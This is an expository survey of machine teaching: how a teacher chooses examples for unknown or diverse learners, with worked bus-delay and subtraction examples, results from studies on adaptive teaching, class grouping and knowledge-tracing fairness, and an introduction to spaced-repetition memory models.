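A teacher who fixes the whole lesson in advance can't tell whether these conditions hold. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) lists several methods that instead let the teacher correct its model as it observes or questions the learner.

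## Teaching a learner whose workings are unknown

A teacher who can watch the learner respond needs to know less about it in advance. In the bus example, a day with a 5-minute delay moved one learner's estimate from 0 to 4 minutes when the teacher had expected 1. The teacher can discover this mistake by asking for the new estimate. The learner moved four fifths of the way toward the example, so 1/(r + 1) = 4/5, and r, the weight of its initial belief, was a quarter of an observation rather than the four the teacher had assumed. After that example the weight is 1.25, so the next example should be 1 + 1.25 × (1 − 4) = −2.75, a day when the bus came 2.75 minutes early, which brings the estimate to exactly 1.

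This works because the answer is exact and the teacher has the right formula for how the learner learns, except for one number. A teacher who knows less has to ask more questions, which leaves less time for teaching.

### Asking before every example

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, study a teacher who asks for the learner's estimate before each example but never revises its assumption, r′, about the weight of the initial belief. If the answers are exact and the learner is Bayesian, each example multiplies the learner's error by

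(r − r′) / (r + n + 1)

where n is the number of examples so far. This factor shrinks as the lesson goes on. A teacher who makes one correction at the start and then shows typical examples reduces the error only in proportion to 1/n. In one of their simulations, the teacher who asked needed 4 examples to reach the accuracy that the other teacher reached after 20.

The advantage can take several examples to appear. With r′ = 4 and r = 0.25, the teacher keeps overcorrecting, so the bus learner's estimate swings between about −4 and 7 minutes over the first few examples. It takes nine examples for the estimate to become closer to the truth than if the teacher had asked nothing, and it stays closer after that.

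Noise in the answers is a bigger problem. If the learner reports an estimate half a minute higher than its real one, the teacher corrects an error that isn't there and pushes the real estimate down by almost half a minute. Melo and colleagues assume that the noise fades to zero during the lesson. If it doesn't, the learner's error stays about as large as the noise, whereas a long run of typical examples would keep reducing it.

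Melo and colleagues also tested the method on 62 engineering students, who had to learn the average monthly rent of a one-bedroom apartment in an undisclosed American city. In each round, a student guessed the average and then saw one rent. The student stopped once a guess was within $50 of the true average, or after 30 rounds. One group saw rents computed from their latest guess, another saw random rents, and a third saw a standard machine-teaching lesson based only on their first three guesses.

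After eight rounds, students in the first group were significantly more accurate than those in either other group. The standard lesson did only a little better than random rents. This is good evidence that feedback can make up for a crude learner model. But the study measured accuracy only during the lesson. The experimenters also presented the computed rents as real, so a student could have ended up with the right average but a false idea of what apartments in the city cost.

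### When the hypothesis class is unknown

Melo and colleagues' teacher still knows that the learner is estimating a single number. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption too. Its teacher doesn't know the learner's algorithm or which concepts the learner can consider. It knows only that the target concept is one of them and that the learner never contradicts an example it has seen.

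Without feedback, such a teacher may have to show everything. Suppose the learner uses a cut-off on one of three features, and the teacher doesn't know which one:

| Item | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | no |
| E | −2 | −1 | −3 | no |
| F | −2 | −3 | −1 | no |

Two examples are enough to teach any one of these learners. A learner that uses feature 2 needs B and E, the items closest to zero on that feature. Without B, it may put its cut-off at 1.5 and get B wrong. Leaving out any other item could cause the same kind of mistake in one of the learners, so a teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to show all six. With 1,000 features and 2,000 items built in the same way, the teacher has to show all 2,000.

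A teacher that can test the learner's current rule after each batch of examples could simply correct any mistake it finds, but this can be very slow. Suppose the correct cut-off is after point 700 and the learner currently puts it after point 400. If the teacher corrects point 401, the learner may move the cut-off by only one point, and the same may happen with each of the next 299 corrections.

Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this by favoring items that the learner gets wrong again and again. Every cut-off that is too low mislabels point 700, and every cut-off that is too high mislabels 701, so these two points soon stand out. The algorithm adapts an existing method for set cover problems in which the objects to cover turn up one at a time:

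1. Give each of the m items a weight of 1/m and a random threshold, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate ln(N/δ). N is an upper bound on the number of concepts the learner considers, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure.
2. Test the learner on every item. If it makes no mistakes, stop.
3. Double the weights of all the mislabeled items until they add up to at least 1. Whenever an item's weight passes its threshold, show that item to the learner with its correct label.
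4. Let the learner update its rule, and return to step 2.

With 1,000 points, N = 999 and δ = 0.1, a learner that puts its cut-off after point 400 mislabels 300 points, with a total weight of 0.3. Doubling their weights twice brings the total to 1.2, and on average about 11 of the 300 points pass their thresholds. If the highest of these is point 676, the learner might next try a cut-off after 680. The weights of its 20 remaining mistakes must then be doubled four times, and the teacher shows 8 or 9 of those points on average, probably including one right next to the boundary.

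If the best possible teaching set has t examples, the expected number that this teacher shows is at most

(1 + t·log₂(2m)) × ln(N/δ)

The proof uses the fact that every wrong rule mislabels at least one of the t items in the best teaching set, since otherwise that set wouldn't rule it out. Each doubling therefore doubles the weight of at least one of those items. An item's weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, so there can be at most t·log₂(2m) doublings. Each doubling adds at most 1 to the total weight, which starts at 1. The chance that the teacher shows an item is at most its final weight times ln(N/δ), and summing this over all items gives the bound.

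For the cut-off among 1,000 points, the bound is about 210 examples, far more than the two an informed teacher needs. But the bound grows slowly, reaching only about 690 for a million points.

Dasgupta and colleagues used the algorithm to shrink training sets. From 4,000 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, it picked 19 examples in five batches, and a support vector machine trained on those 19 did about as well as one trained on all 4,000. From a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it picked 4,445. In these experiments, the teacher stopped once the learner's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of full training, an easier goal than the exact match in the theorem.

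### The price of probing

The bound counts only the examples the teacher shows. The teacher also tests the learner on every item in every round, so the learner might have to give about 22,000 answers for the 1,000-point line. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the algorithm more suitable for machines than for people.

A teacher who knows nothing about the learner's concepts provably must test or teach every item to be sure the learner has them all right. If the teacher skips one, the learner could be wrong about that item and right about all the others.

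The teacher needs fewer questions and fewer examples if the learner can say "don't know" whenever the concepts it still considers possible disagree about an item. The teacher then goes through the items once in random order and shows the label only when the learner doesn't know it. For the cut-off after 700, this takes 1,000 questions but only about 13 examples on average. A program can tell that it doesn't know a label by checking that both labels would fit what it has seen. Dasgupta and colleagues think it is less reasonable to expect this of people, who would have to be aware of every rule they haven't ruled out.

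In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) refine these results and extend them to a learner that can't represent the target, so the teacher can only aim for the best available approximation. They also prove better bounds for two learners that are easier to teach, one that prefers rules close to its current one and one that picks at random among the rules that still fit. Their basic algorithm doesn't require the size of the hypothesis class as an input. It starts with a guess at the size and squares that guess whenever a round produces no examples.

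Their algorithm can reach a given accuracy with far fewer examples than random selection, but it doesn't necessarily get there sooner. In *Time-Constrained Learning*, Filho, Laber and colleagues (2022) gave several teachers as much time as the learner needs to train once on the full dataset. When the learner was a popular decision-tree method, the algorithm did worse than random selection on all 15 datasets. With support vector machines, it did better on only 5 of 13.

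One reason is that the learner has to retrain after every small batch. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, a budget of a million steps allows 143 examples when the teacher adds them one at a time. A teacher who doubles the training set each round can reach 512 on the same budget. Filho and colleagues' own teacher does this, filling about 20 percent of each new batch with examples the learner got wrong and the rest with random examples. With the decision-tree method, it beat purely random examples on 14 of the 15 datasets.

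The teacher includes random examples because showing mostly mistakes can mislead a learner that can't represent the target. Filho and colleagues constructed a small case in which the best rule available to the learner labels every item "yes", although half the items are "no". Whenever the learner adopts this rule, all its mistakes are "no" items, so a teacher who concentrates on mistakes shows mostly those and pushes the learner to a worse rule. When 90 percent of the examples were mistakes, the learner found the best rule in only 8 percent of attempts, even after about two million examples, whereas 1,000 random examples were always enough.

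### When teacher and learner describe items differently

Some teachers know how the learner learns but not how it represents the items. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a linear learner that uses gradient descent and has its own set of features. The teacher represents an item as x, while the learner represents it as Gx. The teacher doesn't know the transformation G or the learner's weights w.

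The teacher can get by without them. The learner's prediction for an item is

⟨w, Gx⟩ = ⟨Gᵀw, x⟩

so it behaves exactly like a learner with weights v = Gᵀw that sees the items as the teacher does. Liu and colleagues call this stand-in the *virtual learner*. If the learner predicts 0.2 for the item (1, 0) and −0.5 for (0, 1), then v is (0.2, −0.5), and the teacher can calculate that the learner would predict −0.1 for (2, 1). In general, the teacher needs one question for each of its own features. It can then choose examples for the virtual learner as if it knew everything.

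G determines how often the teacher has to repeat this exam. A gradient step that moves w along Gx moves v along GᵀGx. If G only rotates the features, GᵀG leaves x unchanged, so the teacher can predict every later step after a single exam. Otherwise its predictions drift, and it has to repeat the exam after each example.

Less informative answers make the task harder. If the learner answers only "yes" or "no", the teacher has to estimate v by active learning, with the roles reversed. The teacher also has to find the length of the weight vector another way, because doubling all the weights wouldn't change any of the answers.

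Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a learner reaches the target faster with their teacher than with random examples. But the learner is only partly a black box, since the teacher is still given its loss function and update rule. Neural networks are harder to teach because there are usually no target weights to aim for and the goal is to do well on new data. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) calls black-box teaching of neural networks a long-standing open challenge.

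### When watching the learner makes no difference

Feedback helps a teacher only if the teacher couldn't have predicted it. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) consider a teacher who knows the learner's hypothesis class, starting point and preferences. They compare the best lesson this teacher can fix in advance with the best lesson it can give while observing the learner's current guess.

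For the learners of the classic theory, a lesson adapted to the learner's guesses is no shorter in the worst case than one fixed in advance. If the learner picks any rule that fits the examples, seeing its current guess doesn't help the teacher, because the learner may switch to any other rule that still fits after the next example. The teacher has to rule out all the wrong rules anyway. The same holds for a learner with one fixed order of preference among rules. Watching also doesn't help with a gradient-descent learner whose starting weights and step size the teacher knows, since the teacher can calculate every step.

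Dasgupta and colleagues' learner can jump in the same way, but their teacher gains from watching the learner because the teacher doesn't know which rules it considers.

Chen and colleagues identify two conditions for feedback to help a fully informed teacher. The learner's next guess must depend on its current one, and the learner must sometimes choose between equally attractive rules in a way the teacher can't predict. A fixed lesson has to work for every choice the learner might make, while an adaptive teacher only has to respond to the choices it actually makes.

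The main example is a learner who believes that the "yes" cells on a grid form either one rectangle or two. The learner prefers to keep the same number of rectangles and to move as few edges as possible. Teaching is hardest when the learner starts with two rectangles and the truth is one. An adaptive teacher first removes the extra rectangle and then adjusts the edges of the other. The best fixed lesson is longer than the adaptive one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to *a*/log *a*, where *a* is the number of cells the starting rectangles cover.

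People seem to revise their guesses in small steps. Chen and colleagues had 215 people draw rectangles around colored cells and then redraw the rectangles after the cells changed. When the first set of cells required two rectangles and the second allowed either one or two, 89 percent of the drawings kept two. However, people could drag the edges of their old rectangles, which made small changes the easiest.

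In a second experiment, 200 people learned from the adaptive teacher, from a greedy teacher that always ruled out as many rules as possible, or from random examples. People needed the fewest examples with the adaptive teacher. Its lead over the greedy teacher was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one, but small when the target was two rectangles.

The experiment shows that the adaptive teacher works, but it doesn't isolate the value of feedback. The adaptive teacher also had a better model of people than the greedy teacher, in whose model learners could jump to any rule. No participant received a fixed lesson based on the better model.

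### Planning when to ask and when to explain

The teachers described so far follow set routines for asking and teaching. A more general approach treats both as moves in one planning problem, called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has these parts:

- **State**: what the learner currently knows or believes, which the teacher can't see.
- **Actions**: the explanations, examples and questions available, each with a cost.
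- **Observations**: the learner's answers, which depend on the state but may be noisy.
- **Belief**: the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible state.

After taking action a and seeing answer o, the teacher updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × sum over s of P(s′ | s, a)·b(s)

The sum accounts for what the action may have taught the learner, and the factor in front of it accounts for what the answer reveals. A plan assigns an action to every belief the teacher might come to hold.

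Suppose a pupil makes mistakes in subtraction either because she always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger, or because she borrows but forgets to reduce the next column. A teacher can find out which by asking her 52 − 18, because the first mistake gives 46 and the second gives 44. Asking 52 − 17 wouldn't help, because both mistakes give 45.

Say that both reasons are equally likely at first, that a question like 52 − 18 points to the right one 80 percent of the time, and that there is time to explain only one of them. If each question uses up time worth 5 percentage points of success, the options compare as follows:

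| Plan | Average number of questions | Chance of explaining the right mistake | Chance minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain at once | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Ask one question | 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Ask two questions | 2 | 80% | 70% |
| Ask until one reason is two answers ahead | 2.9 | 94% | 79% |

A teacher who looks only one question ahead would stop after the first answer, because a second answer would either confirm the diagnosis or return the teacher to even odds. A second question helps only if the teacher plans to keep asking when the two answers disagree.

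Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2011), in *Faster teaching by POMDP planning*, applied this approach to teaching and examined how the plans change under three models of the student. A later journal article, *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016), reports simulations and experiments with people on two concept-learning tasks, in which planned teaching led to faster learning than a baseline. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, partially replicated the model.

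Exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the number of hypotheses, |H|, grows. Even when the teacher sees the learner's current guess directly, as in Chen and colleagues' model, finding the best strategy generally means solving a system of |H|·2^|H| equations. That is about 10,000 equations for 10 hypotheses and 32 billion for 30, so planners for realistic subjects have to approximate.

In *Ask or Tell*, human teachers had to balance questions and instructions while helping a student build a tower of colored blocks. They favored questions more than a program optimized for the same task did, even when this cost them money. The extra questions are a sensible precaution if the teacher doubts their model of the student, though they look like a mistake if the model is right.

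### Confidence in a wrong diagnosis

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the states on the teacher's list. Suppose the pupil has a third problem that isn't on the list, and her wrong answers match each of the two listed mistakes equally often. The teacher that waits for one mistake to lead by two answers will still see such a lead, after four questions on average. It will then assign 94 percent probability to a wrong diagnosis. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the teacher would interpret every answer as evidence for one of the two listed mistakes.

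In the grid experiment by Grislain and colleagues, one simulated teacher assumed that the learner was highly rational, which was only roughly true. It saw only a little of the learner's behavior and misjudged what the learner knew. With learners that could see the whole grid, its demonstrations were significantly worse than those of a baseline teacher with a uniform model of learners. A teacher with the right model of the learner's behavior still did well on equally limited observations, so the poor demonstrations were due to the wrong model and not just the shortage of data.

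A teacher can guard against this by assigning some probability to "something else" and by checking whether the explanation worked. If the pupil still gets 52 − 18 wrong after a clear explanation of the supposed mistake, the teacher should doubt the diagnosis, even if it fitted the earlier answers well.

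## Teaching many different learners with one curriculum

A tutor who finds one pupil's mistake in subtraction can explain it next. In a class, everyone gets the same explanation, although the pupils may hold different beliefs, learn at different speeds or lack different background knowledge. The classroom problem is to choose one set or sequence of examples for all of them.

Suppose Ann and Ben are estimating how late a bus runs on average, and the true average is 0. Ann starts out believing that it runs a minute early (−1) and Ben that it runs a minute late (+1), and each gives that belief the weight of one example. Taught separately, each needs one example. A day when the bus was a minute late brings Ann's estimate to (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, and a day when it was a minute early brings Ben's to 0 in the same way. But neither example would change the other learner's estimate.

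If they share n examples that add up to S, their estimates are

Ann: (S − 1)/(n + 1)  Ben: (S + 1)/(n + 1)

After n examples, the two learners' estimates always differ by 2/(n + 1) minutes, whatever the examples are. The best shared lesson is n days on which the bus was on time, which leaves each learner with an error of 1/(n + 1) minutes. Getting both within 0.1 minutes of the truth takes nine examples, and no finite lesson makes both exactly right.

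### Three aims that conflict

A teacher may want the lowest average error, the best result for the worst-off learner, or as many learners as possible past some threshold. Suppose there are ten learners, each giving the initial belief the weight of one example. Six start at −1, three at 0 and one at +3, and there is time for one example:

| Aim | Best example | Average squared error | Largest error | Learners within 0.1 |
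|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average squared error | 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Smallest error for the worst-off | −1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Most learners within 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 6 |

The lesson with the best average result brings no learner within 0.1 of the correct value. The lesson chosen for the worst-off learner doesn't help the six who start at −1, and it moves the three who started at the correct value away from it. The threshold lesson brings six learners exactly to the correct value but does little to help the one who starts at +3.

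A long enough lesson can bring everyone past the threshold. Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, define the *class teaching dimension* as the size of the smallest lesson after which even the worst-off learner is within a given tolerance. For learners like Ann and Ben, it is

n = r·(s/(2e) − 1), rounded up, and at least 1

where r is the weight of each learner's initial belief, s is the spread between the lowest and highest starting points, and e is the largest error the teacher will accept. (If everyone is already within the tolerance, the teacher needs no examples.) With r = 1, s = 2 and e = 0.1, this gives the nine examples above.

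The formula doesn't include the number of learners, so three hundred people who start between −1 and +1 need the same nine examples as Ann and Ben. If each person's starting belief has the weight of four examples, the class needs 36.

The best shared lesson is aimed at an imaginary learner halfway between the two extremes. This partly supports teaching to the middle, but the lesson still has to be long enough for the extremes, and the halfway point may be far from any real learner. In the class of ten, the halfway point is +1, where no learner starts, and the lesson needs 19 examples. If the teacher ignores the learner at +3, four examples are enough for the others, but that learner ends up 0.7 minutes off. Zhu and colleagues call giving up on some students ethically questionable, but note that it happens.

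### When learners need different background knowledge

Ann and Ben can both make sense of every example, but the learners in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) get nothing from a lesson until they have its prerequisites. In one of the paper's examples, two pupils can count and need to learn multiplication. One must learn addition before spatial arrays (objects in rows and columns), and the other must learn arrays before addition. Each pupil needs three lessons if taught alone, but they need four if taught together, such as addition, arrays, addition again and multiplication.

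Sharing a curriculum can add many more lessons than this. Taşkesen proves that, for any k and L, there are cases in which k types of learner each need L lessons alone but a shared curriculum needs k(L − 1) + 1. With three types and five lessons, that is 13 lessons, and each learner can't follow eight of them. These cases are extreme because the types share only the final lesson. For the two pupils learning multiplication, the formula would give five lessons rather than four.

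Prerequisites also affect how a teacher should divide limited time. If ten identical pupils each need five individual lessons to reach a target and the teacher has time for 40, giving everyone four gets nobody to the target, while giving eight pupils five each gets eight there. The uneven split is clearly better only if the aim is to get pupils to the target, and a teacher who values partial progress might still prefer the even one.

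For some tasks, a longer shared lesson may not help. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes studies learners that infer a task's requirements from demonstrations, and finds that a single demonstration may not be able to teach a mixed class.

### Splitting the class

Putting Ann and Ben in separate groups reduces the teacher's total from nine examples to two. Now suppose a class fills the whole range from −1 to +1. One example can bring a group within the tolerance only if the group's starting points span at most 0.4, so the best split has five groups with one example each. Splitting helps more when learners are stubborn. If their beliefs have the weight of four examples, eight groups with one example each replace a shared lesson of 36 examples.

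Zhu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 ridge regression learners with different penalties on large weights (λ from 0.1 to 10). The target weight was 1, and the teacher accepted errors up to 0.1.

| How the teacher divides the class | Total examples |
|---|---|
| One class | 45 |
| 12 groups of similar learners, with the best boundaries | 12 |
| About 20 equal-sized groups of similar learners | 21 |
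| One learner per group | 1,000 |

The shared lesson repeats one slightly exaggerated example 45 times, giving the item 1 the value 1.101. With the learners split into 12 groups, the teacher can match the exaggeration to each group, so each learner sees one example instead of 45. For the learners with the strongest preference for small weights, that example has the value 10.5. Teaching all 1,000 learners individually would make them more accurate, but none would need fewer examples.

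Splitting a class into groups helps only if the learners in each group are similar. When Zhu and colleagues assigned learners at random, each group needed about as many examples as the whole class, so splitting multiplied the teacher's work.

Sorting learners by similarity may limit what classmates learn from one another, an effect this model leaves out. Zhu and colleagues mention an argument from education research that large classes let students learn from each other's mistakes. *Nonparametric Teaching for Multiple Learners* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that teaching several programs together was faster than teaching them one after another, particularly when the programs could communicate. Each program had its own target, so this supports the argument only indirectly.

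### Teaching a class step by step

Different starting points matter much less when the learners use gradient descent, because the best example for a learner with a single weight doesn't depend on where it starts. If Ann and Ben learned this way with the same step size, one example would bring them both to the target in one step. Different step sizes are harder to handle, because the best example for a slow learner makes a fast one overshoot.

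Yeo and colleagues designed a teacher for a whole class of these learners. It knows every learner's step size and watches everyone's current weights. At each step, it does the following:

1. It chooses a size g for the next item, small enough that nobody overshoots so far as to end up further away.
2. For each learner, it calculates the share of squared error that an item of this size would remove along its own direction, which is s·g²(2 − s·g²) for a learner with step size s.
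3. It picks the direction in which the item removes the most squared error on average across the class, and gives the item its correct label.

To bring the average squared error below ε, this teacher needs on the order of min(d, N) × log(1/ε) examples, where d is the number of weights and N the number of learners. Teaching each learner separately would take on the order of N × log(1/ε) examples in total. The saving is possible because learners with 25 weights can be wrong in only 25 independent directions, so even in a class of 300, many share the same errors and one example can help them all. Yeo and colleagues also prove a bound for the stricter aim of bringing every learner close to the target, which can take longer because it depends on the slowest learner.

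A class with mixed learning speeds takes longer to teach, though this is not obvious from the formula. If step sizes range from 0.05 to 0.25, a teacher who tunes each item to the fastest learner removes only a fifth of the slowest learner's error per item. Yeo and colleagues therefore suggest dividing learners into groups in which the fastest is at most twice as fast as the slowest. This class would need three groups.

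To decide how many groups to use, they add up the costs to both sides:

cost(K) = T(K) + λ·S(K)

T(K) is the total number of examples the teacher gives to K groups, S(K) is the average number each learner needs, and λ is the weight given to the learners' time. One class is best if λ is zero, because only the teacher's effort counts, and individual teaching is best if λ is very large. In simulations with 300 learners, grouping by speed took the teacher more effort when the learners were similar, but less once their speeds differed enough.

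In another simulation, 60 learners had to tell butterflies from moths, and each made one of four kinds of mistake that the researchers had found in real people's answers. When the whole class was taught together, the teacher began with a tiger moth. This was ideal for learners who mistook tiger moths for butterflies, but those who mistook butterflies for moths needed to see butterflies. Teaching learners in separate groups by type of mistake took only a few more examples in total, and each learner needed far fewer.

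Yeo and colleagues also used handwriting from 1,014 children to generate sequences of letters for a robot to write and a child to correct, with different sequences for shaky, rotated and distorted writing. The sequences look sensible, but all of these experiments used simulated learners.

### One lesson for a crowd

Many websites pay large numbers of people to label images, and it may not be practical to diagnose each worker first. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, computed one sequence of examples for everyone. They model a worker who keeps a rule until an example contradicts it, then jumps at random to another, favoring rules that have done better so far. After a lesson, the probability that the worker holds a rule is proportional to

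starting probability × product of 1/(1 + e^(α·c)) over the examples the rule gets wrong

where c is how confidently the rule gives the wrong answer and α is how much a contradiction counts. The starting probabilities can also be read as the shares of the crowd that hold each rule, so a lesson for one worker whose rule is unknown is also a lesson for the crowd.

With α = 2, a rule that is barely wrong about an example (c = 0.1) keeps 45 percent of its weight, while one that is confidently wrong (c = 2) keeps 2 percent. Clear examples can therefore almost eliminate the worst rules. The algorithm, STRICT, repeatedly adds the example that removes the most weight from wrong rules, counting each rule in proportion to its error rate. It started with easy examples and moved on to harder ones, though it wasn't programmed to do so.

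Finding the shortest lesson is NP-hard, as in the set cover problem, but there is a limit to how much longer STRICT's greedy lesson can be. If the right rule starts with probability p and the teacher wants an error of at most ε, STRICT needs at most log(1/(pε)) times as many examples as the shortest lesson that brings the error down to pε/2.

Singla and colleagues tested their algorithm, STRICT, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To find out which rules people used for butterflies and moths, they had 60 workers label 160 images and estimated a rule for each worker. For woodpeckers, they considered 339 simple rules based on features such as the color of the crown. They then taught new workers with STRICT, with random examples, or with a lesson designed for the classic learner, which discards a rule after one contradiction. Afterwards, these workers classified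 images they hadn't seen, without feedback.

| Task | Workers | STRICT against no teaching | STRICT against random examples | STRICT against the classic lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two invented insect species | 780 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05 |
| Butterflies and moths | 300 | p = 0.01 | No test reported | No test reported |
| An endangered woodpecker and two others | 520 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.07 | p = 0.002 |

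This is good evidence that one shared lesson can improve a mixed crowd's accuracy on new images. The evidence that the lesson has to be optimized is weaker, since the advantage over random examples was of borderline significance in both tasks with a reported test. The study measured only average error, which is enough if a website needs accurate labels overall but doesn't show whether the weakest workers improved.

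### Who loses when the lesson fits the average learner

If learners differ in speed, a curriculum for the average learner costs slow learners knowledge and fast learners time. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, simulate students who have a fixed chance of picking up a skill at each exercise, 5 percent for slow learners and 30 percent for fast ones. If everyone does the same number of exercises, these chances imply:

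| Number of exercises chosen so that 95% master the skill among | Exercises | Slow learners who master it | Fast learners who master it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learners | 9 | 37% | 96% |
| Learners of average speed (17.5%) | 16 | 56% | 99.7% |
| Slow learners | 59 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Tutoring software can do better by estimating from each student's answers whether the student has mastered the skill, a method called *knowledge tracing*. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated this method and found it much more equitable than giving every student the same amount of practice, but still inequitable when the software's model of learning was inaccurate.

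Tschiatschek and colleagues describe software that stops giving exercises on a skill when the estimated probability that the student has mastered it reaches 95 percent. If the software models every student as a fast learner, it stops too early for slow learners, and only 61 percent of them master a single skill, compared with 97 percent under the right model. Raising the threshold to 99.8 percent brings slow learners' mastery to 95 percent over a course of 20 skills, but fast learners then do about 175 exercises instead of 121.

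A model fitted to both groups also gives fast learners extra exercises in this case. They do 170, while slow learners master about 95 percent of the 20 skills. Software that starts without the student's type and updates an estimate of it after each answer does about as well for both groups over 20 skills as software given the student's type from the start.

A sixfold difference in speed may be unrealistic. *'Fast learners' started out ahead* (Jacobs, 2023) describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which students using educational software learned at very similar rates and differed mainly in what they knew beforehand. If that holds more widely, teachers should group students by prior knowledge rather than by apparent speed.

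*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that a common sequence fails beginners. It reports a trial with 770 high school students in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. Everyone had the same lessons and chatbot tutor, but half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest. On a written exam without AI, the students whose problems were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already had some programming skill gained almost nothing (0.008).

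Chung and colleagues explain that fixed sequences usually suit the median student and can't adapt to different learning speeds. However, the difference between the two groups' gains could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.14, judging by the reported p-values. The fixed sequence also followed ordinary practice, and the best possible shared curriculum might have closed part of the gap.

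### Grouping depends on the diagnosis

A teacher who gives Ann and Ben separate lessons has to know which is which. If Ann gets Ben's example, her error stays at 1, whereas one shared example would reduce it to 0.5. Separate lessons therefore have the lower average error only if the teacher misdiagnoses fewer than half of the learners. If the teacher averages squared errors to give large errors more weight, the limit is a quarter. When the alternative is nine shared examples, the limits fall to 10 percent for average error and 1 percent for average squared error. For a teacher who cares most about the worst-off learner, separate lessons are better only if no learner is misdiagnosed.

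A fast gradient-descent learner in a slow group may overshoot further with every example, while a slow one in a fast group still makes progress. If the learner's speed is uncertain, it is therefore safer to treat it as fast. For the simulated students in knowledge tracing, it is safer to assume a slow learner, because treating a slow student as fast ends practice too early.

A model can predict two groups' answers equally well and still be an unfair basis for teaching them. Tschiatschek and colleagues built such a model for two simulated groups that differed in how fast they learned and how often they guessed correctly. It scored 0.67 for both groups on a standard measure of how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. But when the software used this model to decide when to stop, one group mastered 29 percent of the skills and the other 75 percent. With the correct model for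 each group, both mastered about 96 percent, even though the prediction scores were further apart, at 0.74 and 0.67.

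## Spaced repetition: scheduling reviews against a model of memory

*Spaced repetition* means reviewing items at intervals, which usually grow. A flashcard program has to handle more variation than a classroom teacher, because every learner forgets every word at a different speed. But every review is also a test, so the program can treat each learner separately. Spaced repetition has more users and more data than any other form of optimal teaching. By 2016, more than 150 million people had enrolled in courses on the language app Duolingo (Settles and Meeder, *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, 2016). The developer of Anki, a popular flashcard program, has given researchers 1.4 billion logged reviews from 20,000 users' collections.

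In spaced repetition, the teacher usually has a fixed set of items, rather than designing examples, and decides only when the learner should review each one. The goal is for the learner to be able to recall the items while spending as little time as possible on reviews.

A *forgetting curve* gives the probability of recall as a function of the time since the last review. The simplest one is

p = 2^(−t/h)

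where t is the time since the review and h is the *half-life*, the time it takes for the probability of recall to fall to 50 percent. *Target retention* is the recall probability at which the program schedules the next review.

The *spacing effect* is the finding that people remember more when they spread out their study. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published experiments on his own memory in 1885, could recite sequences of 12 syllables after a day of cramming. He needed only half as much practice for a similar result when he spread it over three days. The effect also occurs within a single session. In the five experiments of *Going beyond the spacing effect*, people learned words better when they saw each word several times briefly than when they saw it once for the same total time, although the benefit was smaller when the words came in random order.

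### Models of memory

The half-life formula is an *exponential* curve, in which the probability of recall falls by the same percentage every day. In a *power-law* curve, the decline slows down over time. A simple version is

p = (1 + t/s)^(−α)

where s sets the time scale and α the steepness. Schill (2026), in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition*, derives a related curve by assuming that the rate of forgetting varies from card to card. Learners forget the fast-fading cards first, so a card that has survived for a long time is probably one that fades slowly.

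The two curves are hard to tell apart at short intervals. If α is 1 and both curves give 90 percent after 1.52 days, they continue as follows:

| Days since last review | Exponential curve | Power-law curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 81% | 82% |
| 10 | 50% | 58% |
| 30 | 13% | 31% |
| 60 | 2% | 19% |

*ACT-R*, a general theory of human cognition, treats each past review as a separate memory trace that fades by a power law. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each review, the strength of the memory is

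ln(t₁^(−d₁) + t₂^(−d₂) + …)

and stronger memories are easier to recall. In a version that Pavlik and Anderson published in 2005, a trace fades faster if the memory was still strong at the time of the review. Cramming therefore leaves traces that fade quickly, which explains the spacing effect.

*Half-life regression*, which Settles and Meeder developed for Duolingo, keeps the exponential curve and estimates the half-life from the learner's record with a word:

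h = 2^(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

The x's include the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and the θ's are weights fitted to the logs. Two older methods are special cases with hand-picked weights. In a common version of Sebastian Leitner's 1972 box system, each right answer doubles the interval and each wrong answer halves it, so the weights are 1 and −1. Paul Pimsleur's recorded language courses from the 1960s made each interval about five times as long as the last, whether or not the student remembered the word.

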